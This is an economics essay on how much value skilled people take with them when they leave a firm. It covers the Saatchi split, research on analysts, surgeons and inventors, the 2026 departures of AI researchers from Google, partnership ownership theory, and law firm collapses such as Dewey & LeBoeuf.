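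British Airways and Mirror Group soon withdrew their accounts. The shares fell 4.5p to 107.5p on the day of that news, half a penny above their 12-month low, and The Independent expected them to fall sharply when trading resumed. British Airways, a client for 13 years, later held a contest for its account and gave it to Maurice's new agency. By the end of 1995 the old agency had also lost Mars, Gallaher, the retailer Dixons and BT Global. Marketing Week's *Tempestuous times fail to knock Saatchi from top agency position* (1995) put the six accounts at an estimated £149 million in billings, the money clients spend on advertising through an agency.

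Yet the old agency was still the largest in Britain. Its billings rose 5% in the year to September 1995, to £308.56 million. This slightly overstates its performance, because the year began in October 1994 and included some spending by clients who later left. Even so, the agency kept a great deal of business after losing both founders, several of its leaders and six big clients.

The damage looked even smaller for the group as a whole. The Independent calculated that British Airways and Mirror Group together brought in less than £10 million of revenue, under 1.5% of the group's total. Almost all the staff who left had worked in the London office, which accounted for 7% of group revenue. The loss of Mars was the main worry. A Dr Russell, speaking for the company, told The Independent that 80% of the institutional shareholders had wanted Maurice out and that the group made little money on the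 departing accounts. He had good reason to play down the losses, but the revenue figures for British Airways and Mirror Group also suggest that the damage was small.

Rajan and Zingales write that Maurice took "a sizeable portion of the firm" with him. That seems fair for the London agency but too strong for the worldwide group. The case shows that clients and colleagues may follow a person whom the owners have every right to dismiss. Still, the owners dismissed Maurice, refused to reverse the decision and kept most of what they had, although the firm lost accounts. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had to abandon their decision.

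Rajan and Zingales believe the directors made their real mistake much earlier, when they let Maurice acquire so much power. His pay may have looked excessive by industry standards, but it was not excessive given that power. The board had overseen appointments and salaries but left management to decide who reported to whom and who saw which clients. If several people had known each large client well, a dismissal would have put less business at risk. Zenith, the group's media-buying company, did have some protection against such a loss. It was thought to hold its work for Mars under an entirely separate contract, and in the week Maurice left, Mars moved £5 million worth of brands back to it.

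## How much of a person's value leaves with the person

British Airways followed Maurice Saatchi to his new agency, which suggests that it valued him more than the firm he had left. Many professionals assume that they too could take their value anywhere. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, describes the belief that a star at Goldman Sachs could do just as well at Morgan Stanley, because knowledge workers own what they need for the job. That belief must be roughly true if owners' rights mean little wherever people are the key asset. Researchers can test it by measuring portability, the share of a person's performance that survives a move to another employer.

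### What happens to people who move

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares, did worse immediately after changing banks, and that the decline lasted at least five years. This happened even though the job looks very portable, since an analyst who covers airlines at one bank can cover the same airlines at the next. The data follow analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996, according to a working paper by Groysberg and Nanda.

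How much a star's performance fell after a move depended on where they went and with whom. The decline was worst for stars who moved to a less capable bank and for those who moved alone. Stars who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years. Those who moved to a more capable bank, or who took members of their team along, had no significant decline.

Stars who moved to better banks didn't slip, which suggests that the decline among other stars who moved wasn't just a return to normal after an unusually good year. It's harder to rule out that analysts whose colleagues are willing to follow them are exceptional to begin with, in which case the team may deserve less of the credit.

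Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano avoided much of this problem by comparing individual heart surgeons' results at the different hospitals where they worked in the same year. Their 2006 paper, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that surgeons did significantly better at a hospital the more operations they had recently performed there, while operations elsewhere made no significant difference (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009). A surgeon who operates 150 times a year at one hospital and 20 times at another seems to benefit from the 150 only at the first.

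Surgeons travel between hospitals, but anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually stay at one. Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that familiarity with a hospital's assets explains their result, and those assets could include its staff as well as its equipment.

Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, found more direct evidence that colleagues matter. Chen used claims for two heart procedures from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience (a fairly large but common difference) reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%.

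Some people can take nearly all their value with them when they leave. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives the examples of hair stylists, massage therapists and restaurant chefs, whose devoted customers may follow them to a new address. A stylist works mostly alone, with tools that any salon has, while the analysts and surgeons depend much more on other people.

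### What happens to the people left behind

To measure how much a company loses when someone leaves, several economists have studied unexpected deaths, which are unlikely to depend on how the work was going. Resignations are a poor guide because people often quit when a project is already failing and its results would have got worse anyway.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* that an inventor's premature death had reduced co-inventors' earnings by 4% and their patents, weighted by citations, by 15% eight years later. They used tax and patent records for all American patent inventors from 1996 to 2012. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues counts 4,714 inventors who died prematurely. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing how co-inventors' careers changed after the death with how other inventors' careers changed over the same period.

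The study covers inventors in general, so the loss of a rare genius can't explain the result. Jaravel and colleagues also ruled out disruption at the company as the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams, where experience of working together had made the collaboration more valuable. A death takes this value away from the surviving teammates, and a resignation probably takes it away from both the company and the inventor who leaves.

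Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. There were 8,220 collaborators, according to a UC San Diego press release, or about 73 for each star. The loss per star was therefore equivalent to the work of four to six collaborators, in addition to the star's own. No single university would bear the whole loss, since many co-authors work elsewhere. Output fell more sharply among collaborators whose research overlapped more with the star's, so losing the star's ideas may have mattered more than losing the star's labor.

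A field can recover from a star's death even if the star's collaborators don't. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a later paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen. After a star died, collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the field. This is good for science but only partly reassuring for an employer, because the newcomers may work for a competitor.

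### Why leaving together is worth more

If much of a person's value lies in working with particular colleagues, a group that leaves together should keep more of it than the same people leaving one by one. The analysts who moved with colleagues fit this, and so do inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. But inventors who had worked together were likely to move to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. Much of the value of a company's teams can therefore survive the company's failure.

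In the bargaining formula, portability affects b, the staff's outside option. The ten programmers who bargained as a group got 65 of the 100 their company earned, assuming each could earn 4 elsewhere whether or not the others came too. If each could instead earn 7 when they all moved together, because they would keep the colleagues they work best with, their joint outside option would rise from 40 to 70. With the company's outside option still at 10, the formula would give them 70 + (100 − 10 − 70)/2 = 80.

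When people leave together, they hurt the company more, and each of them loses less if they can find somewhere that will take the whole group and has the equipment it needs. Ten people who could only get jobs at ten different companies could still do great damage by leaving, but they would also hurt themselves, so their threat to leave is harder to believe.

Founding a new firm is one way to keep a group together. In *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?*, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012) used US Census Bureau data linking employees in legal services to their employers. They found that higher earners were less likely to leave than lower earners, but those who did leave were more likely to start a new firm. In a 2009 working paper, Campbell and colleagues reported that departures to new firms hurt the old firm more than departures to established competitors.

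One plausible reason is that a lawyer who joins an established firm will find associates, clients and a filing system already there, while a lawyer who founds one will probably look to the previous employer for them. Founders may also be better lawyers. Either way, the number of people who leave is a poor measure of the danger to a firm, since two lawyers who leave to open an office nearby may do more harm than five who join five different rivals.

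### What AI researchers can take with them

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The broad method is public. Shazeer, one of the researchers who left Google in 2026, helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Making a very expensive training run work is harder than knowing the broad method.

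A team training a large AI model has to choose the mix of data and decide how quickly the weights should change. It has to judge whether an improvement in a small test will hold at a hundred times the size. If the model suddenly gets worse in the middle of a run, the team must decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved version. It also has to keep thousands of chips working together even though some of them regularly fail. Much of this is tacit know-how, which people use without being able to write all of it down.

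A researcher who leaves can remember both good designs and failed ones. Knowing that an idea wasted six months at one lab could save another lab the same six months, if the researcher is free to share it. The code, records of past runs, weights and computers stay behind, as do the colleagues who understand the other parts of the system. In *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu and Lü (2026) recall that Jeff Dean, then Google's best-known engineer, told the outlet years earlier that machine learning needs systems engineers and algorithm specialists to work together.

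None of the studies above covers AI researchers, so their findings apply only by analogy. A researcher who moves alone should perform somewhat worse at first, as the analysts did, but perhaps not by much if the new lab is at least as well equipped. A two-year dip, like the one analysts had after moving between equally capable banks, would be serious in AI, where a lab may release several generations of models in that time. But big AI labs use similar methods and often hire from each other, so a newcomer may have less to relearn than an analyst or a surgeon.

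### The departures from Google in 2026

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nine years. Shazeer had been back at Google for less than two years. He had left in 2021 to co-found the start-up Character.AI, and Quartz (2026) reports that he returned in August 2024 through an agreement with the start-up. This was a licensing-and-hiring deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026) puts the price at $2.7 billion.

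On 5 August, Jeff Dean left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Gemini's two remaining co-leads were among those who left, on the same day Google named a new person to run Gemini's development. All three of Gemini's leaders had left within about two months.

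Dean's group kept its working relationships by leaving together, but it still needed computers. According to Huxiu, Google invested in the new company, will be its cloud supplier and is providing its computing for the first year. The four had an excellent outside option, and Google provided part of it. Its investment also let Google keep a financial interest in people it could not make stay.

Jumper's case is different because Google itself had been splitting up his old team. Liu and Lü report that by August nearly a quarter of the original core AlphaFold team had left, and the others had moved to work on Gemini, coding or genomics. If close-knit teams are worth as much as Jaravel and colleagues found, an employer can lose some of that value by reorganising a team, even if nobody resigns.

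### What the share price can and cannot measure

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell after both sets of departures. On Monday 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement, they dropped by as much as 7% before closing down 5.08%. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean publisher Herald, put the loss in market value at $225 billion, the largest one-day loss in the company's history. On 5 August the shares fell 4%, according to *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News.

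Dividing the June loss equally between Shazeer and Jumper would value each of them at about $112 billion. That is more than 40 times what Google had paid to bring Shazeer back, and the earlier price included a technology licence. An employee, like Marshall's head clerk, can be worth far more to a company than it pays them, but a gap this large suggests that investors were reacting to more than the loss of two people's work.

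Other news also pushed the shares down in June. Quartz mentions an interview, published the day before, in which Microsoft's chief executive described AI models as increasingly interchangeable. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) reports notable falls that day at Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and quotes a strategist worried about poor returns on AI spending. The Nasdaq fell 1.32%. Subtracting that from Alphabet's fall leaves a little under 4 percentage points, but this rough correction can't remove the effect of news that affected Alphabet more than other companies. Rallies, a stock-market website, says Alphabet owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, whose shares dropped 16% that day.

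The August fall is even harder to interpret. On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The flagship version of the latest Gemini model was also late, having missed a planned June launch. Nobody can tell from a single price change how much was due to Dean's group, Hassabis or worries about the delay.

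Departures can also move a share price by changing what investors believe about the firm. Shazeer and Jumper knew far more than investors did about Google's unreleased work, so investors may have taken their decision to join competitors as a bad sign about it. An analyst quoted by Quartz said the moves raised concern that Google was losing the contest for top AI talent. If investors marked the shares down for that reason, part of the fall reflected problems that Google would have had even if both men had stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in June, so they had no public share price to show whether investors thought they had gained what Google lost.

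Poor financial results later moved the shares much more than either set of departures. On 29 October they fell by more than 12% after Alphabet reported negative free cash flow and lower revenue than investors expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026). Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that it was the shares' worst day in over 20 years. The loss of researchers might have contributed to the disappointing revenue, but four months is a short time for such an effect to appear. In the study of academic stars, the effect on collaborators appeared only several years after the death, according to MIT's announcement, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008). If research at Google works similarly, the share price on the following Monday can only be a guess about damage that has yet to happen.

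## Why professional firms are often owned by the people who work in them

When Shazeer and Jumper left Google, most of the shares that lost value belonged to other people. In a law firm, the key staff who could leave are usually the owners. Investment banks, consultancies, accountants and advertising agencies were traditionally owned this way too. One reason, in Hart and Moore's theory, is that a skilled group should control a business that is productive only when most of the group takes part. But software companies also depend on skilled people, and Levin and Tadelis (2002), in *A Theory of Partnerships*, knew of few if any that were partnerships, so something else about professional work must matter too.

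### The cost of deciding together

In 1972 Alchian and Demsetz suggested that fewer professionals would work for conventional owners because their work is harder to supervise. A foreman can see whether dockers are loading a truck, but directing a lawyer who is preparing a case is harder. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann disagreed in his 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise*. Levin and Tadelis quote his view that firms in the service professions monitor individuals "remarkably closely", because it is fairly easy to see how much each person does and how well.

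Hansmann also argued that jointly owned firms have trouble making decisions when their owners want different things. Tax lawyers probably want much the same things from their firm. If pilots, mechanics and check-in staff owned an airline together, votes on pay would set one group against another. On this view, workers should own firms mainly where they do similar work. That fits law and medicine, but it doesn't explain why programmers, who also do similar work, rarely own software companies together.

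### A promise to clients who cannot judge quality

Levin and Tadelis think partnerships exist to reassure clients. Someone who loses a lawsuit often can't tell whether the lawyer was bad or the case was hopeless, so a law firm can make money by hiring mediocre lawyers and charging as if they were good. A partnership has less reason to do this because, in their model, partners share profits equally and so care about profit per partner, while a company maximises total profit.

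The figures in this example are invented but follow the model. Suppose a town has 100 lawyers, the value of whose work is spread evenly from nothing to $100,000 a year. Each could earn $60,000 in another job. A firm costs $400,000 a year to run, apart from pay, and for each lawyer it employs, clients pay it the average value of its lawyers' work. The best plan is to employ the 40 lawyers whose work is worth more than $60,000. Their work is worth $80,000 on average, so the firm takes in $3.2 million. After running costs and $60,000 for each lawyer, $400,000 is left.

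If clients always know how good the lawyers are, a company will do this, but a partnership will be too choosy. The partners admit a newcomer only if she brings in at least as much as each of them takes home, so they stop at about 28 lawyers.

Suppose clients notice a change in quality only half the time, and a lawyer worth $50,000 applies to a firm that already employs the best 40 lawyers. She adds $50,000 to the firm's income if clients notice and the usual $80,000 if they don't, or $65,000 on average. That is more than her $60,000 salary, so a company hires her. Clients expect companies to do this and pay less from the start. The company ends up with about 53 lawyers, worth about $73,000 on average.

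The partners would turn her away. Each of the 40 takes home $70,000, and she would bring in only $65,000, so admitting her would reduce everyone's share. Clients can work this out too, and they go on paying $80,000.

| | Company | Equal partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Clients always see quality | 40 lawyers, gain of $400,000 | 28 lawyers, gain of about $330,000 |
| Clients see it half the time | 53 lawyers, gain of about $310,000 | 40 lawyers, gain of $400,000 |

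The gain is what the firm earns beyond its running costs and what its lawyers could have earned elsewhere. In general, a newcomer is expected to bring in

mq + (1 − m)p

where q is the newcomer's worth, p is the price clients pay on trust, and m is the chance that they see the true quality. A company hires anyone for whom this exceeds the going wage, and a partnership anyone for whom it exceeds the average partner's share.

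Levin and Tadelis's model predicts partnerships where quality depends on individual talent and clients have trouble judging it. They suggest that software companies aren't partnerships because buyers can assess software fairly easily. They give a similar explanation for the "up or out" rule, under which junior lawyers either become partners or leave. Partners let go of even juniors who would earn the firm more than they cost, because keeping only the best makes the firm's promise of quality believable.

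Equal sharing can break down, though, when other employers can also recognise talent. Suppose the ten best of the 40 partners, those worth more than $90,000, get offers of $75,000. They leave because their share is only $70,000. The remaining 30 are worth $75,000 on average and still have to cover the running costs, so their share falls to about $61,700. Any partner offered slightly more than that now leaves too. A company could have kept the ten by paying them an extra $150,000 in total, without cutting anyone else's salary.

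Levin and Tadelis suggest that some partnerships use non-compete clauses to stop this unravelling. A Georgia court upheld one that barred a clinic's departing doctors from practising within 25 miles for three years. Professional rules generally forbid American law firms from using such clauses.

### Passing on a skill that nobody can write down

A firm's reputation also depends on the people who will do the work in twenty years. Junior bankers learn to handle a client or a complicated deal by working beside someone who already knows how. No contract can specify how well a senior banker should teach, and a salaried one might not bother.

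Morrison and Wilhelm argue in *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital* that partnership gives senior people a reason to train juniors by tying up their money. A partner can't sell his share before clients learn how skilled he is. An unskilled person would therefore refuse a partnership, because the firm's reputation would fall while he still held his share. Older partners need buyers for their shares when they retire, so they have to train juniors well enough that they will want to buy.

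Partnership also discourages people from moving. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* (Chen, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) argues that partners stay because their stakes are hard to sell, while juniors have trouble moving because partnerships are opaque to outsiders, so rival banks can't easily tell how good a junior is.

Sharing profits gives partners more reason to teach when the firm is small. If ten partners share the profits equally, a partner who spends a week teaching gets a tenth of the benefit. With 200 partners, he gets half a percent and may leave the teaching to somebody else. However, a partnership that stays small has few people to share the cost of a large investment.

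### Why investment banks stopped being partnerships

The New York Stock Exchange barred its member firms from selling shares to the public until 1970. The partners of Salomon Brothers, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley, among other banks, sold to outside investors in the 1980s. Goldman Sachs went public in 1999, the last of the largest banks to do so.

*The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) attributes the timing of the partnerships' decline to technology that made bankers' personal skill less important. A later article by Morrison and Wilhelm, *Two Modes of Investment Banking*, contrasts bankers who rely on trust and judgment with "technocratic" bankers, who emerged after 1970 with computers and financial engineering and rely on formal rules and contracts. A banker needs years of apprenticeship to bring together a nervous seller and a secretive buyer. But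 an interest-rate swap sets out each side's obligations in writing, and a bank with better computers and more capital can handle more swaps.

Trading in particular needed money that partners did not have or might not leave in the firm. Goldman Sachs lost heavily on bond trading in 1994, and several partners then withdrew their capital. Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, give this as a main reason the firm changed its legal form to limit its partners' liability. A partnership can lose a partner's skill and capital at once, whereas a public company keeps the money its shareholders originally put in even if they sell their shares.

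If partnership had held banks and clients together, those ties should have weakened as the banks grew. Chen and colleagues tested this on 16,280 sales of shares and bonds between 1960 and 1998 by companies that had previously used one of 30 banks. The share of companies switching banks rose from a low of 21% in 1970 to a high of 60% in 1988. Companies were more likely to leave banks with more capital or more partners, even though those banks could offer more services.

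Banks may have grown for reasons that also affected their clients. To address this, Chen and colleagues used the cost of computing when each partner was promoted, assuming that partners promoted in the computer age would be keener to adopt new technology and expand. The result held, but it depends on that assumption. Some bankers seem to have reached the same conclusion about size. In 1988, Bruce Wasserstein and a colleague left First Boston to found a small firm that mainly gave advice.

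Diao and colleagues found that banks took on riskier clients after giving up unlimited liability, under which partners could lose their personal wealth if the firm failed. The companies they took public were younger and more often in technology, and the average credit rating of their bond clients fell by about one notch. Existing clients' share prices fell by 0.4% on average around the time the change was announced. Smaller clients, and those that had sold shares through the bank, later cut their investment by about 12 to 14%.

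However, the banks did not obviously become careless. They took as long to prepare a share sale as before, and their new clients turned out badly no more often. This is some evidence against the idea that clients lose a guarantee of quality when a partnership ends, though it doesn't directly test Levin and Tadelis's model, which is about whom a firm hires.

Diao and colleagues also checked banks that sold shares to the public without any change in the bankers' liability, and did not find the same pattern. So the banks probably changed their behaviour because personal liability ended, not because outside shareholders arrived. The main comparison covers only six banks, all of which chose when to convert, and Diao and colleagues do not claim a causal effect. Most partnerships today have limited liability, so personal liability has also become a weaker reason for caution in firms that their staff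 still own.

### Power among partners

Partners who own a firm together have to decide how to divide the profits. American law firms traditionally paid partners by seniority, regardless of who brought in the clients, a system known as lockstep. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in 1985 that lockstep pay in a large firm insures partners against falling demand for their specialty. Merger lawyers subsidise bankruptcy lawyers in a boom, and the reverse happens in a recession.

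Merger lawyers might leave their firm during a boom. Gilson and Mnookin wondered why any partner would leave. They reasoned that her current firm knows her value better than a rival does, so a rival that wins her has probably paid too much. But *Law Firms and Their Partners Revisited*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that a lawyer can easily be worth more elsewhere. The new firm may have an office near her clients, or fewer conflicts of interest that prevent it from taking their work. She may also leave because she dislikes her colleagues.

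Events have supported the essay's view. With a few exceptions, such as Cravath, Swaine & Moore, firms have given up lockstep and pay partners largely for the clients they control. In one survey the essay cites, 85% of firms had hired lawyers who brought business with them, and 47% had lost lawyers who took business away. The essay also describes a decline in training. Morrison and Wilhelm's theory would predict this when people no longer expect to stay, but the essay also blames clients who refuse to pay for juniors to learn.

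Managers in a partnership have an awkward kind of authority because the people they direct are also their employers. A managing partner who wants to merge with another firm or change the pay scale may need the partners' votes, and so has to lead largely by consent. This is less true of the biggest firms. According to the essay, some have hundreds or even thousands of partners, and central managers run the business while even partners who own a stake have little day-to-day say. Many firms also have "nonequity partners", who are in effect employees with the title of partner. In downturns firms have laid off large numbers of partners, which is unusual treatment for owners.

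Partners with equal votes can still have unequal bargaining power. One of them may control a client whose fees cover half the office's costs. If the other partners outvote her, she can leave and may take the client, much as Maurice Saatchi did after his shareholders removed him. The owners of a partnership face this threat from one another instead of from their staff.

### Which firms outsiders can own, and where AI labs fit

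Law firms are weaker evidence for these theories than they seem, because American lawyers are not free to choose outside ownership. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to practise in a for-profit company in which non-lawyers have a say in decisions. Investment banks faced a similar restriction until 1970, and most of the large ones later sold to outside owners. Many advertising agencies, which had no such restriction, did the same at around the same time. Law firms might also have sold if the rules had allowed it.

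In 2010 the management scholar Andrew von Nordenflycht sorted knowledge-intensive firms by how much capital they need and whether their staff belong to a regulated profession. A law firm needs little capital and has strict professional rules. An advertising agency also needs little capital but has no comparable rules, so either its staff or outside investors can own it. A biotechnology company needs a great deal of capital before it has anything to sell, and few scientists could pay for it themselves.

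Levin and Tadelis doubt that low capital needs fully explain why some firms are partnerships. Software companies needed very little capital and still weren't partnerships, while Goldman Sachs raised large amounts in the 1980s as a partnership. They also point out that mixed ownership creates a conflict over hiring, because outside investors want the firm to keep hiring as long as total profit rises, while partners want to stop once newcomers would reduce their own shares of that profit.

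Outsiders can most easily own a firm when it needs more money than its staff have, when clients can judge what they are buying, and when no professional body forbids it. An AI lab meets all three conditions. Its computers cost far more than its researchers could pay. Customers can test a model on their own work before they commit to it, which they can't do with a lawyer's handling of a lawsuit. No professional body restricts who may own a lab. Sharing profits equally would probably fail too, since the best-known researchers can get much better offers than their colleagues.

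Customers can't judge how carefully a lab checked an AI model for rare but serious dangers. Turning the lab into a partnership would not obviously help. In Levin and Tadelis's theory, partners protect quality by being selective about colleagues, which is different from being cautious about a product. Unlimited liability might make researchers more careful, but their personal wealth would cover little of the harm from a major accident, and many would refuse to work on those terms.

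An AI lab can depend on scarce people as much as a law firm does and still have outside owners. Its staff can own shares without having a partner's authority. OpenAI's employees, for instance, can't vote out its directors the way partners might replace their managers.

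## How a few departures become a mass walk-out

Partners who own their firm can usually vote out its managers, but they also share the loss when one of them leaves. John Morley, in *Why Law Firms Collapse*, argues that this makes law firms unusually fragile. Chrysler and Delta Air Lines kept most of their employees through bankruptcy, but Morley knows of no large partner-owned law firm that has reorganised its debts in bankruptcy and survived. Many of the firms that collapsed were still profitable when they closed. He compares their collapse to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because others are doing so. Each departure from a firm likewise gives the remaining people more reason to leave.

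### Why partners follow one another out

Suppose ten partners each bring in $2 million a year, and their firm owes $8 million a year in rent, pensions and loan payments. They split the remaining $12 million equally, so each gets $1.2 million. A rival would pay any of them $1.1 million, so nobody has a reason to move. Then two partners leave after a quarrel. The firm still owes $8 million a year, so the other eight share the remaining $8 million, or $1 million each. The firm still makes a profit and can pay its debts, but all eight would earn more at the rival.

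In real firms the damage is often worse. The first to leave tend to be partners who bring in much more than they take home, because a rival can offer them a raise and still profit. American professional rules also require a firm to return a departing partner's investment. Howrey, which collapsed in 2011, returned more than $113 million in capital to departed partners in 2010, when its revenue was $262 million.

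Partners also have a legal reason to leave early. If a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors can often reclaim profits it paid to partners while insolvent. Suppose a firm becomes insolvent a year before it files for bankruptcy. A partner who stays to the end may have to return a year's profit share, while one who leaves ten months before the filing may have to return only two months' worth. Creditors can't reclaim salaries in this way, because the firm owed that money for work.

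Morley reviewed 37 large firms that collapsed between 1988 and 2017, using news reports, court records and interviews. Typically, profits slip from a peak, and then a senior partner leaves with a group of colleagues and clients, often after losing a power struggle. Another group follows within a few months, and then whole departments leave at shorter intervals. The 16 firms with records of partners' moves lost, on average, about 11% of their partners in the last six months before collapse and almost 16% in the last twelve, while departures from similar healthy firms did not accelerate. The true figures are probably higher, because the records include only partners who later appeared at a new firm.

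The firms' finances had worsened only moderately. Charts in *Why Law Firms Collapse* (The Practice, 2017), a shorter version of Morley's paper, show that average revenue in the year before collapse was a little over 80% of its level two years earlier, and profit per partner was over 90%. However, Morley's list contains only firms that collapsed, so it can't show how often a few departures lead to nothing worse.

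### Dewey & LeBoeuf, 2007 to 2012

The largest law firm failure in American history began with a merger in October 2007, just before the financial crisis. The new firm, Dewey & LeBoeuf, had more than 1,300 lawyers. Its revenue fell 15.3% in 2009, to $809 million, according to Insurance Journal's *The Dewey Chronicles* (2012).

Dewey had promised some partners fixed pay for several years, whatever the firm earned. It used these guarantees to hire stars from rivals and to satisfy existing partners who complained or threatened to leave. In October 2011 the chairman, Steven Davis, told the partners that about a third of the 300 or so had guarantees. A guarantee protects its holder from the effects of other people's departures, but everyone else bears more of the loss. If three of the eight remaining partners in the earlier example were guaranteed $1.2 million each, the other five would get only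 $880,000 each.

On 27 January 2012 Davis showed the partners a pie chart of the firm's 2011 earnings. The firm had earned about $250 million, but about half was already committed to retired partners' pensions and to pay owed to some partners from the two previous years. Groups began leaving within weeks, and 12 leading insurance lawyers went to a single competitor. Some of those who stayed asked for more pay. Morley reports that as the firm's condition worsened, the pay of Morton Pierce, a prominent merger lawyer, rose from $5 million a year to $8 million, and he demanded a lump sum of $60 million to stay.

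By the end of April the firm had removed Davis as chairman, its merger talks had failed, and the partners knew that the Manhattan district attorney was investigating. According to the firm's count, reported in Insurance Journal's *Dewey & Leboeuf Files for Chapter 11 in Record U.S. Law Firm Collapse* (2012), more than 160 partners had resigned by 11 May, 15 weeks after the pie chart. *The Dewey Chronicles* put the number at about 200. The firm dismissed 433 of its 533 New York employees and filed for bankruptcy on 28 May.

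The firm then pursued its former partners for money to pay its creditors. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recorded in *In re Dewey & LeBoeuf LLP* that about $400 million paid to partners since the start of 2011 was open to legal claims. About 400 of roughly 670 partners settled for a total of about $71 million. The firm's advisers thought insolvency would be easier to prove for 2012 than for 2011, so pay from the final months was the most exposed to claims, as Morley's account would predict.

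Morley regards debt mainly as a symptom, because declining firms borrow to keep up partners' pay and so delay a run. He writes that Dewey took on most of its debt in its final year, but other accounts make this doubtful. According to the criminal indictment, as reported in ABA Journal's *How Dewey management's rosy picture masked an ugly truth*, the firm already had more than $100 million of debt in 2008. It sold at least $125 million of bonds in 2010 and owed about $230 million to banks and bondholders at the end.

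Dewey's accounts were unreliable too. Its finance director admitted in a plea agreement that the financial statements the firm gave lenders were false. In 2018 a federal court entered judgments against two other former executives over the bond sale, according to the SEC's *Steven H. Davis, et. al* (2018). Dewey was probably in worse shape than its reported profits suggested, and other failing firms may have been as well. Morley warns that the profit figures come from the firms and may be flattering.

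### Whether outside investors would slow a run

Morley claims that a law firm owned by investors would be much less likely to collapse. Suppose investors owned the ten-lawyer firm and paid each lawyer a salary of $1.1 million. The investors would make $1 million a year. If two lawyers left, the investors would lose $800,000 a year, but the other eight lawyers would still get $1.1 million each. The investors could not withdraw what they had put in, so the firm could use it to pay the lawyers until the money ran out.

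His main example is Slater and Gordon, an Australian firm that in 2007 became the world's first law firm to sell shares to the public. In 2015 it bought part of a British company whose accounts had greatly overstated its value, and Slater and Gordon could not repay its $741 million of debt. It kept paying its lawyers normally for two years, until its lenders took 95% of the shares, and the firm survived. In a partnership, the partners would probably not have worked for two years without profits to share.

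One survivor is weak evidence, as Morley partly concedes. Slater and Gordon mostly handled injury claims and other consumer cases. Someone hurt in a car crash probably chooses a firm rather than a particular lawyer, so Slater and Gordon's lawyers may have had few clients to take with them if they left.

A run later destroyed RBG Holdings, a listed company that owned two London law firms. Ian Rosenblatt, who founded one of them, was in a stand-off with RBG's board, and the Law Gazette quoted him as saying that his colleagues were "desperate to be out of the clutches of RBG". On 31 January 2025, 40 of them left for a new firm he had set up, according to Global Legal Post's *Fladgate picks up 25-strong Memery Crystal team as exits continue*. A team of 25 at RBG's other firm then moved together to a competitor. Legal Futures' *Listed firm to wind down after failing to find administrators* reported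 that RBG would close. Rosenblatt was also RBG's largest shareholder, with over 20%, according to City AM's *Clashes, drama and heaps of debt*, so this was partly a dispute among owners. But trainees and support staff followed him too. Even when investor ownership protects people's pay after colleagues leave, they may still want to go.

Other explanations put more weight on debt and bad management. The consultancy Hildebrandt International studied 80 American law firms that failed between 1998 and 2004, and summarised its findings in the Law Society of Scotland's *The anatomy of law firm failures* (2008). Almost half had internal problems such as weak leadership or partners with incompatible goals, and 45 had split up at least partly because of competition. Many had borrowed heavily. The final collapse often began with overexpansion, a failed merger or the loss of important partners, and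 usually took only weeks.

Hildebrandt's findings and Morley's theory may both be right, since the findings mostly explain how firms get into trouble and the theory explains why they then collapse so quickly. Morley adds that a run is more likely when the trouble affects only one firm, because partners have nowhere better to go if a recession reduces profits everywhere. Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Dallas firm, had to pay $81.55 million over fraudulent tax shelters, a cost that its competitors did not share. It shrank from 600 lawyers to 281 before it dissolved.

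### How many must leave before the rest follow

Whether people leave can depend heavily on what they expect their colleagues to do. In a simple model, a company has 100 people, and staying is worth 10 − 0.1n to each of them, where n is the number who have already left. The value might fall because of lower pay, missing colleagues or stalled projects. If everyone could get a job worth 6 elsewhere, they would be better off leaving only once more than 40 people had gone. If another company made everyone a standing offer worth 9, they would be better off leaving once more than 10 had gone.

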